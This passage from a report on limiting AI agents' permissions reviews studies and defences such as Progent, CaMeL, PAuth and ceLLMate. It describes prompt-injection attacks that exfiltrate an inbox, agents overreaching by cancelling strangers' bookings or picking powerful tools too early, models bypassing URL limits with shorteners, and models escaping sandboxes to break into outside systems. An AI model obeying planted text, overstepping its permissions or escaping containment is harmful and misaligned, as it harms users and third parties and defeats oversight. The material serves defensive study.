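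Xu found permissions in Google's and Microsoft's published tables that allow fewer methods than an alternative but more methods that can change something. For example, to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can use a BigQuery permission that allows 286 methods or a read-only permission for Google's whole cloud platform that allows 565. By Xu's count, 144 of the methods under the BigQuery permission can change something, compared with 61 under the broader one. A solver that picks the permission with the fewest methods, as MiniScope does, would choose the BigQuery permission without telling the user about the other option.

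Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, had no unique smallest set of permissions. The rate was only 3.2% for Google's services, whose permissions are more finely divided. Xu generated these tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages describe the tables and may not hold for the jobs people give to agents. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks.

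Microsoft ranks each permission's power from 1 to 4, but these levels don't settle which minimal set to grant. In one task, the two minimal sets reach 355 and 11 endpoints (addresses that accept requests), yet both are at level 4. Microsoft could remove many of these dilemmas by adding narrower permissions. Since both sets cover the task, a permission for only what they have in common would cover it too, and would be smaller than either. At the studio, that would be permission only to read the timetable.

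Until then, someone has to choose a set of permissions. Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger sets and told them to take the one that granted the least additional authority. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Xu also compared the options' risk by the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the permission gave administrative powers. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permissions, which makes sense when they differ in kind, as at the studio. When one option is better on every measure, a program can discard the other without asking that person.

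### Whether models choose the less powerful tool

Even with carefully set permissions, an agent will often have several tools that could do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose a less powerful one. Each of its 544 scenarios has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds.

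Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early, before trying all the ordinary ones, in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Most of this early use followed errors from the ordinary tools. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. *FORTIS* (2026) also found that leading models often chose broader skills and tools than they needed for email, online shopping and file tasks.

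Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its premature use of powerful tools. One small model refused far more harmful requests after this training, but its rate of premature use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. That makes sense, because changing an employee's manager is a harmless request that the model has no reason to refuse. Training aimed directly at premature use worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to about 27%.

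Models may also choose badly because nobody tells them how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to every tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, show why it matters what a test counts:

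| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved premature use but hardly changed how often the model ended up with a powerful tool, because it still turned to one after trying all three ordinary tools. It could have finished the task by calling any of the ordinary tools again, as instructed. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time didn't reduce premature use in any model, so the information about power seems to matter.

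GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more scenarios safely with the instruction alone than with the combination. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed only 19.9% of scenarios when it received nothing extra. This might irritate a user, but the agent in the university case should have done the same when the calculator failed.

These studies didn't include newer models such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which may choose better. The scenarios are also simpler than real work, because the less powerful tool is always sufficient. In real work, an agent can't know in advance whether it will be. Labels and instructions still take almost no effort to add. But even with the best combination, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so an owner who can't tolerate a particular action should withhold the permission for it.

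### Permissions that are harmful in combination

A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time can miss the danger of giving an agent several together. In the GitHub attack, the agent could read text from strangers, read private code and post publicly. An agent with all three abilities can be tricked into leaking its user's secrets, but many useful tasks need only one or two.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because they can act through one another. For example, an agent that cannot open a confidential file may be able to approve another agent's request to open it. An agent may also write to a document that a second agent reads and acts on, which gives the first agent some influence over everything the second can do. Parisel proposes mapping these connections across an organisation and examining what each connected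 group could do together. The map shows possible influence, so it may flag many harmless arrangements. The paper illustrates the method with an example but does not test it in a real organisation.

One response is to forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, as the third part of Noyan's system does. One rule removes permission to send web requests from any agent that can also read the company's database, except in a department that needs both. When the classifier was working, the rules removed nothing. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the rules removed it because the department's ceiling contained both.

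Taking one permission away before granting the other doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. An agent that has read private code still has it in the text it is working from, even if its permission to read has expired. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would therefore keep a record of what the agent has held during a session, and would stop it from publishing anything after it had handled both private data and text from strangers. Its sub-agents would inherit the record. The publishing ban would also block a user who legitimately wanted to move private code into a public repository, so the owner would have to approve an exception.

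Parisel's objection is a good reason to add such rules, but narrow permissions are still useful because an agent with three permissions can combine them in far fewer ways than an agent with forty.

### The booking errand with narrower permissions

In the hypothetical studio errand, the agent could do anything the member's account allowed. Suppose the studio now offers tokens and its server checks which kinds of action a token covers, but still doesn't check how far ahead a booking is or whose place the agent is cancelling.

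| Request | Token for making bookings | Token for making bookings and cancelling the member's own |
|---|---|---|
| Book this Tuesday | Accepted | Accepted |
| Book months ahead | Accepted | Accepted |
| Cancel the member's own yoga place | Refused | Accepted |
| Cancel a stranger's place | Refused | Accepted |

The member asked only for bookings, so the first token is the right one. It prevents the yoga cancellation, which fixing the server could not have prevented, and it also protects the stranger. But the bookings months ahead still go through, because they need the same permission as this Tuesday's.

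If the member asks the agent to swap yoga for the Tuesday class, the agent needs the second token. Its documentation limits it to the member's own bookings, but the server doesn't enforce that limit, so the token can cancel anyone's booking. Calculating the task's permissions more carefully on the member's side can't fix this. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in MiniScope, whose guarantee applies only to services that behave as documented.

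A small studio may well not offer tokens. The member could then use a program that holds the session cookie and gives the agent only a tool for making bookings. This works as long as the agent can't access the cookie or the logged-in browser some other way.

Narrow permissions would have done even less in the Medicare case. The statistics site was open to anonymous visitors, so the model started without needing a user's credential, and it gained its additional powers from the site itself. In the property map case, too, Mythos 5 used tokens it found in the site's settings file. Nobody on Anthropic's side had issued those tokens or could have narrowed their permissions.

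## Can rules outside the model block a forbidden action?

A permission to cancel bookings covers every booking that the server will cancel. A program placed between the model and its tools can be stricter, because it can check which booking each request would cancel. When the model requests a tool call, ordinary code in this program compares the tool's name and arguments (details such as a booking number) with a list of rules, then runs the call or refuses it. The same call under the same rules always gets the same decision, whatever reasoning led the model to request it.

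Training a model never to do something doesn't guarantee that it won't. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a check works 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends checking every tool call against declared rules before it runs. Many developers don't seem to do this yet. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study, only 9 of 35 developers had controlled which data and tools their agents could use.

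### A rule for cancelling bookings

When the studio member asks the agent to swap yoga for the Tuesday class, a rule can limit it to cancelling the member's own reservations:

```
when the agent calls cancel_booking(booking_number):
    booking = look up booking_number in the studio's records
    if booking exists and booking.member = logged_in_member:
        allow the call
    otherwise:
        refuse it and tell the agent why

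when the agent makes a call that no rule covers:
    refuse it
```

The checker has to determine whether the call is a cancellation, which booking it concerns, who holds that booking and who has logged in. It can get the first two facts from the tool's name and argument, but it should get the others from the studio's records and the login session, because the agent could be wrong about them. If the studio doesn't let members see who holds other bookings, the checker can fetch the member's own list and refuse any booking number that isn't on it.

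This rule protects the stranger's place even though the studio's server doesn't. It would still allow the yoga cancellation in the original errand, where the member asked only for bookings. To prevent that, the rule would also have to require that the user has agreed to this particular cancellation. Even "the member's own reservations" is ambiguous. If the member booked a place for a friend in the friend's name, the rule blocks the cancellation.

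The rule also depends on the agent cancelling bookings with a tool called `cancel_booking`. An agent that works from screenshots requests a click at a position on the screen instead. That request contains no booking number, and a different button may appear at the same position a moment later. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) say in *Progent* that their rule-checking system does not yet cover agents that click on screens.

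Rules are even harder to enforce when an agent writes its own web requests. The checker may receive only a call to run a script, and would have to work out which requests the script will send and what the server will do with them. The gym agent sent its cancellation to the booking system's API, so a rule on a cancellation tool would have protected the person on the waitlist only if the agent had no other way to send that request.

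One solution is to check web requests, since a click that changes a booking sends a request to the server. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system called ceLLMate that does this for browser agents. It needs information from the website's developers about what the requests mean.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Researchers built most of these checkers to stop prompt injection. An agent receives its user's request and the contents of emails, files and web pages as text, and has no reliable way to tell which text it should obey. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email from Alice, which are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those recent emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent may follow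 both sets of instructions, and the user, who gets the summary as expected, may never notice the theft.

An agent can't ignore all instructions in emails if the user has told it to follow the ones from Alice. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that follows emailed instructions to browsers and other programs that load new code while they run. Engineers restrict what that code can do and track where it came from. Agents have no equally dependable way to restrict what instructions can make them do or to track where those instructions came from.

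Prompt injection is a case of the confused deputy problem, which Norman Hardy described in 1988. In this problem, someone who lacks authority tricks a go-between that has it into misusing it. Here the go-between is the agent, which can open the user's inbox when a stranger can't. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way round authorisation, in which the stranger uses the user's authority through text that the agent reads. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say the problem arises because authority belongs to the go-between as a whole, when it should be tied to each operation.

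In the gym case, there is no sign that anyone tricked the agent. It misused Andrew's access while trying to help him. Tying authority to each operation would work here too, because a checker can block a cancellation regardless of why the agent requested it. However, a high score against prompt injection doesn't prove that a checker would stop this kind of overreach.

The usual test for prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the agent operates a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, where the testers have planted instructions in places such as emails and files. Ordinary code then checks the result, such as whether money has moved. The test measures both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its real task. *AgentDojo*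 describes its attacks as relatively simple. A newer test, AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) also uses, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful.

### Rules that change during the task

Shi and colleagues' Progent uses an AI model to write the rules and ordinary code to enforce them:

1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first rules. In the email example, they allow only a search for Alice's email, by sender and subject.
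2. Code checks every call. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the code refuses any call that no rule covers. The agent receives an explanation and can try something else.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, so text planted there can't influence it. If the rules might need to change, the model then reads the result and proposes new ones.
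4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow no additional calls, they take effect immediately. Otherwise they need approval.

Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect without approval only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allows every call that P′ allows.

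After the agent reads Alice's email, it needs tools for reading other emails and posting to Slack, and adding them requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules can limit its posts to that name without approval. The stranger's instruction might fool the model into proposing a rule that lets the agent send email, but the solver would detect the extra permission and hold it for approval.

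Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo test and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test, ASB. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. In these tests, the researchers approved every extra permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo instead, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the rule updates needed approval.

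The first set of rules accounted for most of the reduction, cutting the attack success rate to 2.5% by itself. AgentDojo's attacks often call for an action unrelated to the user's task, such as sending email when the user wanted a summary, so a rule-writer can forbid that action before the agent starts. Overreach can be harder to exclude because it may use the same tool as the task. For example, an agent allowed to cancel the user's place in a yoga class can use the same tool to cancel a stranger's. Progent can allow the first cancellation and block the second only if its rules limit the booking number as well as the tool.

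### A plan written in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. It divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that would complete the task. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the program uses a restricted version of the Python language.
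2. A second model handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It can extract an address or a date, but it can't rewrite the plan.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether data from those sources may be used in that way.

For example, a rule could let the agent send a document to an address the user typed but not to one it found in a stranger's email. Engineers can also analyse the plan before the agent acts.

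This protection can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and Progent with newer models than the original studies used. With Claude Sonnet 5, an agent completed 86.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without CaMeL and 64.9% with it. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the completion rate fell less, from 77.3% to 73.2%. Progent did not lower the completion rate when Sonnet 5 wrote its rules, but lowered it by about 5 percentage points when Haiku 4.5 wrote them.

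In return, CaMeL was stricter than Progent. The researchers gave the attackers' calls directly to each checker. With Sonnet 5, CaMeL would have allowed 16 of 609 attacks, and Progent would have allowed 34. These figures are not directly comparable with Progent's 1.0% attack success rate, because in an ordinary AgentDojo run an attack also fails if the agent ignores the planted text.

CaMeL can fail at ordinary work. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust a standing rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change the payment from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL refused this correct change, probably because the new amount depended on the notice, a file where an attacker could have planted text. A booking agent could have the same problem, since class times and booking numbers come from the studio's website.

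CaMeL's most useful protection against overreach may be that it plans before the agent meets an obstacle. A plan to book Tuesday's class contains no cancellations, so the agent has less room to improvise when the class is full. But if the planning model itself includes cancelling a stranger's place in the plan, tracking where the data came from won't necessarily reveal the mistake. The researchers did not test CaMeL on a case like this.

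CaMeL also slows agents down. In published results collected in *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL and another system, AgentArmor, took roughly three to nine times as long as an unprotected agent.

### Limits taken from the user's request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues designed PAuth because ordinary OAuth permissions cover types of operation, not their details. A bank can give an agent permission to make transfers when the user may have asked only for a transfer of $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, the user's request sets the limits, and the services that receive the agent's calls enforce them.

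In the researchers' main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, provided the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles this as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it without being detected. Citi and Chase each receive a copy.
2. At each company, a model translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software then works out which calls the company should expect.
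3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns it in a signed message, which the agent passes on to Chase.
4. Chase checks Citi's signature, recalculates the payment and compares the result with the agent's call. If they match, the payment goes through. If they don't, Chase asks the user.

The rule for Chase allows the agent to pay exactly a quarter of the balance to the user's Citi card if the balance is over $1,000. With a balance of $1,200, the agent can pay $300. If it tries to pay $301, or to send the $300 to someone else, the system asks the user about that exact payment.

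Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them adapted from AgentDojo. They also wrote 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using an unrelated tool, or ignoring a condition such as a budget. PAuth blocked all 634. It allowed all 100 tasks once the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, it allowed 71 and required the user's approval for the other 29, for instance because the details were in a file. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service must translate the request itself.

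These results are more relevant to overreach than Progent's scores are, because the researchers didn't rely on planted text to produce the forbidden calls. PAuth treats the agent as untrusted whatever the reason for its behaviour. The researchers repeated the tests in OpenClaw, the program from the gym case, and got the same results. But the services were simulated, and the researchers chose the forbidden calls themselves.

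PAuth would work well for the swap from yoga to the Tuesday class. The request implies one cancellation and one booking, so an attempt to cancel a stranger's place would lead to a question. PAuth would not prevent the bookings months ahead, because the member asked for them. The checker could stop those only if it had the studio's seven-day rule as well as the user's request.

It would also be hard to introduce, because every service would have to run a model and read the user's full request, including parts meant for other services. A studio that doesn't check who owns a booking is unlikely to install such a system. The researchers suggest that an organisation could instead run the checks in its own trusted program and pass approved calls on to websites, which wouldn't need to change.

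### Filtering tools at each step

Betser and colleagues' AgenTRIM changes which tools the agent can use as it works. It labels each tool low-risk or high-risk before the agent starts. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all the low-risk tools for that step. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools it named. If it proposes a mixture, AgenTRIM delays the high-risk calls.

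A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning. The outcome therefore still depends partly on a model's judgement.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM reduced successful attacks from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent also completed 77.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 71.1%, but took about 1.8 times as long and cost twice as much to run. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used one planted instruction to visit a website. AgenTRIM treated the tool for visiting pages as low-risk because it only reads information.

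The same default would miss some overreach. The agents that collected data from the Victorian health agency and the property map were reading information, even though the owners may not have wanted them to have it. Betser and colleagues note that organisations can label tools that read sensitive information as high-risk. But labelling every tool as high-risk made the agent much worse at completing tasks.

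### Calls that no task needs

A checker can get a perfect score on AgentDojo's usual measures even if it would allow a dangerous action, as long as the agent doesn't attempt that action during the test. To find these gaps, Ajar takes each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and generates calls that the task needs, along with many more that it doesn't need. It then gives these calls to the checker without running an agent.

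Some unneeded calls matter more than others. Reading the wrong file gets a weight of 1, while an irreversible action that affects another person or moves money gets 27. By that standard, removing the stranger from the gym's waitlist would get the highest weight, since the agent couldn't undo it. The score for each checker is:

leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls it allows ÷ total weight of all the unneeded calls

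The table shows the results with Sonnet 5 as the model behind each checker. In AC4A, an earlier system by Sharma and another colleague, a model writes the permissions once for each task. The researchers built the first and last rows from AgentDojo's own solutions as reference points.

| Checker | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the right tools, with any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | Not tested |
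| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% and 64.9% |
| List of the right tools and exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | Not tested |

Checking a tool call's arguments clearly helps, since even a perfect list of tool names leaves over a third of the weighted risk. AC4A, Progent and CaMeL have leakage rates too similar to rank, but their effects on ordinary work differ greatly. Progent's leakage also falls to 3.4% when Ajar tests it at every step of a task, because its rules narrow as the agent learns more.

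The rent task is an example of leakage. Progent allowed the correct change to 1,200, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0 or 0.01, because its rules limited the tool but not the amount. Even without an attacker, an agent could make that mistake and leave the landlord unpaid.

The best evidence about overreach in these tests comes from Ajar and from PAuth's 634 calls. Neither measures how often an agent would attempt these calls, so a leakage of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of oversteps would succeed. The same four researchers created Ajar and PAuth and have not run Ajar on PAuth.

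### Who should write the rules

Handwritten rules can be very effective, although few people would write new ones for every task. On ASB, rules written by Shi and colleagues stopped every attack, whereas rules written by a model let 3.9% through. Most of the model's failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. People make mistakes too, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that errors in the rules can open security holes or break functions that users need.

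When a model writes the rules, it may write different ones for the same task, even though the code enforces any given set identically every time. Ajar ran each system three times on identical input. Any two Progent runs agreed on only 92.5% to 95.3% of calls, and AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% across the three runs. In all four systems that Sharma and colleagues tested with both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, a smaller share of needed calls got through with Haiku 4.5.

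Rules that change during a task can also become wrong. Progent sometimes allowed a legitimate call when the agent did the steps in one order but refused it when the agent did them in another valid order. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could instead lead an update to loosen the rules. Progent's solver detects such updates, but that helps only if whoever approves them pays attention.

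The four models tested with PAuth made no translation errors, although the researchers acknowledge that the tasks were favourable. If a model misses a step, the user usually gets an unnecessary question, because PAuth allows only calls that the translated request implies. The request still has to be clear. A model that took Andrew's ambiguous question about the waitlist as a request to move him up might have written the cancellation into the rules.

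People and models can each write some of the rules. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add fixed rules, which take priority over those the model writes for the task. For example, the rule about whose booking an agent may cancel is the same for every member and task, so a person can write it once and test it carefully. A model can then decide whether the current task involves cancelling a yoga booking, where a mistake would affect only the member who asked.

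## What can sandboxes and browser restrictions contain?

A rule about cancelling bookings doesn't work if the agent can send a cancellation without going through the checker, as it can with a command line and an open network connection. Developers therefore also run the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses it can reach. These limits apply to everything the agent runs there, including scripts it has written.

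### What a sandbox separates

The agent's tools usually run in a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the host computer's operating system but has its own files and running programs. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of. Either way, the agent can open only the folders that the developer has copied or connected. A mistaken command might delete the agent's copy of a project, but it can't delete the user's photographs.

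Network traffic leaves the sandbox through a gateway, a program that blocks any request to an address that isn't on a list of permitted ones (an allowlist). An agent that summarises a company's documents might need to reach only the server that stores them. If an attacker plants an instruction to send the documents to the attacker's own server, the gateway blocks the connection even if the agent tries to follow the instruction.

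The gateway can also hold the credentials. The agent sends its request without a key, and the gateway adds the key before forwarding the request to a permitted address. As with a password manager, this stops the agent from leaking the key but not from using the access it grants.

Anthropic asked its outside testers to follow a strict version of this design after its models attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the API of the model under test, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers for the company's research systems. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. If a model gets through one layer,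 the next should still stop it.

### Keeping the agent's browser apart

Someone who uses a browser agent may have more to lose from their logged-in accounts than from the files on their computer. A separate browser profile helps, because each profile has its own cookies and saved passwords. If the studio member gives the agent a profile they have used to log in only to the studio, the agent can't open their email or bank account.

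Running the browser on the AI company's computers, as ChatGPT agent does, keeps the agent off the user's machine. But it doesn't protect the accounts that the user logs in to through that browser from the agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with an attack on the agent itself, which worked about half the time. If the user had logged in to fewer accounts during the session, such an attacker could have impersonated them on fewer websites.

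### Google's limits on which sites a task can use

Google's Chrome agent can work in the user's own browser, where many accounts may be logged in. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google planned to confine the agent to the sites that its task needs. The limits apply to origins. An origin is roughly one website's address, such as the domain of the studio's booking system. Each session has two lists:

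- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may receive.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

An agent buying the ingredients for a recipe can be given read-only access to the recipe site and read-write access to an online grocer. Text planted in the recipe can't make the agent access the user's bank account, because the agent has no access to the bank's site. The grocer is the only site to which the agent can send what it has read.

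A separate component decides which sites are relevant. It doesn't receive untrusted web content, so planted text can't influence it directly. Chrome checks each new site with this component before the agent moves there. Chrome also stops the model from seeing content embedded from unlisted sites, such as adverts. A web address can carry private information to whoever receives it, so Chrome lets the model write only addresses that are already known and public.

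Unlike this design, the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act. Parker gives no figures for how often the limits stop harmful or useful actions. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating breaches of the agent's security boundaries.

Even the full design has only two levels of access to a site. Once the studio's site is read-writable, the lists can't allow booking a class while blocking cancelling one.

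### Naming the action behind a click

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, built a browser extension that can make this distinction, because it checks the web requests that clicks produce. Blocking particular routes through a browser doesn't work well. When the researchers stopped an agent from going straight to a certain website, it used a search engine and clicked on the result. Their system works as follows:

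1. The website publishes an agent sitemap, a list that gives each kind of request a name. For Amazon, one entry would identify the request that places an order.
2. The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies for the named actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition, such as a total of no more than $50.
3. A model reads the user's request and picks the smallest set of policies that covers it. It sees no web pages while doing this. The user then confirms the choice.
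4. The extension checks every request from the agent's browser session and blocks any that the policies don't allow.

Conditions are easy to get wrong. An agent with a $50 limit could place two $49 orders, so the extension can also count orders. The extension may have to read the total from the page, and if the agent changes a quantity and checks out immediately, it could compare the old total with the limit. The researchers slow the agent down to prevent this.

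In a test of 209 tasks for shopping, travel and programming websites, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set of policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. One mistake was treating a wishlist as a shopping basket. The models were less reliable when they also had to fill in details such as a price limit. On 32 such shopping tasks, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time.

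To test the blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that imitated an agent fully controlled by an attacker. The user's task was to comment on or upvote a reported problem on GitLab, a website for software projects. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is strong evidence that the enforcement works, since it didn't depend on a model resisting the attack. But every attack needed an action that the policies ruled out. Meng and colleagues say that their system can't prevent misuse of an action that the policies allow. The agent could still post any comment on GitLab, just as a permission to submit forms would have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

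The extension adds little delay. Visiting 11 pages took 13.9 seconds without it and 14.9 to 16.0 seconds with it, depending on the sitemap's length. An agent's model normally takes much longer than this added delay to decide what to do.

Writing the sitemap is the larger burden. The researchers made one for GitLab by hand, with 51 operations, and compare the work to writing API documentation. A small studio probably wouldn't bother, although the company that supplies its booking software could write one sitemap for all its customers. If the sitemap leaves out an action or describes it wrongly, the user may be no better protected than before. Vague requests are also a problem. If a user asks to "purchase a coffee maker" without naming a shop, ceLLMate grants no access.

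The system also depends on the agent being able to act only through web pages. An agent with a command line could send requests outside the browser, where the extension can't check them, so it would also need a sandbox.

### The site that the agent has to reach

These measures mainly protect the user's computer and the websites that the task doesn't involve. They protect the studio's website much less, because the agent has to reach it to book a class. The studio's exposure depends on how finely the limits divide its site. The table applies five possible limits to the four requests from the studio errand, assuming that the studio's server still accepts every request.

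| What the agent may do | Book this Tuesday | Book months ahead | Cancel the member's own yoga place | Cancel a stranger's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the whole site | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Use only the timetable and booking addresses | Possible | Possible | Depends on the site's addresses | Depends on the site's addresses |
| Read only | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
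| Read, and send booking requests | Possible | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read, and send booking requests for the next seven days | Possible | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

An ordinary allowlist allows or blocks whole sites. Web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway outside the browser can normally identify the site a request is going to but not the page. A finer limit requires either decrypting the traffic at the gateway or checking requests inside the browser, as ceLLMate does.

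Limiting the agent to certain pages helps only if the website keeps its functions at separate addresses. If bookings and cancellations go to the same API address, an agent that can make a booking can also cancel one.

Read-only access is the easiest of the finer limits to enforce. Browsers generally fetch pages with GET requests and submit changes with other types, mainly POST, so a gateway can allow GET requests and block the rest. This suits an agent that only has to look up a timetable. It isn't perfectly safe, because some badly built sites change their records in response to GET requests. It can also be inconvenient, since some sites use POST for searches. And it doesn't protect information that the owner didn't mean to give out, which was the problem with the property map.

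For a booking, it is best to allow only certain kinds of request. The fourth limit in the table protects the stranger even if nobody fixes the server. The fifth also enforces the studio's seven-day rule, but somebody has to write that rule into a policy first. A studio that can do this can probably also add the check to its server, where it would apply to every visitor.

Restricting the agent to approved sites would not have helped Services Australia, because anyone writing an allowlist for the question about skin medicines might well have put the agency's statistics service first. Allowlists are also hard to write for research tasks, because nobody knows in advance which sites will have the answer. A developer can instead add sites as the agent proposes them, as Google does, but a component that checks only for relevance would have approved the statistics service too.

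### Where containment failed

The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests didn't have to escape the test environment to reach the internet, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest known break-in had happened in January. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's first review missed it because the transcript was in a separate batch that the company found only in August.

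Anthropic has since said that it needed several layers of defence but relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also wants them to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often starts looking for a solution elsewhere.

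Claude models got around the limit on URL length by using URL shorteners, which worked because the limit didn't restrict where a URL led. A gateway with an allowlist could have blocked connections to the shortening service.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a combination of AI models without their usual guardrails because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models escaped by using a software vulnerability to reach the open internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

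OpenAI then removed many of its research systems' outside connections but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. But on 20 September, a model in training got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and reached another company's chatbot. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* attributes the escape to a misconfiguration. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and had teams of agents attack its own defences. Business Standard quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services still connected.

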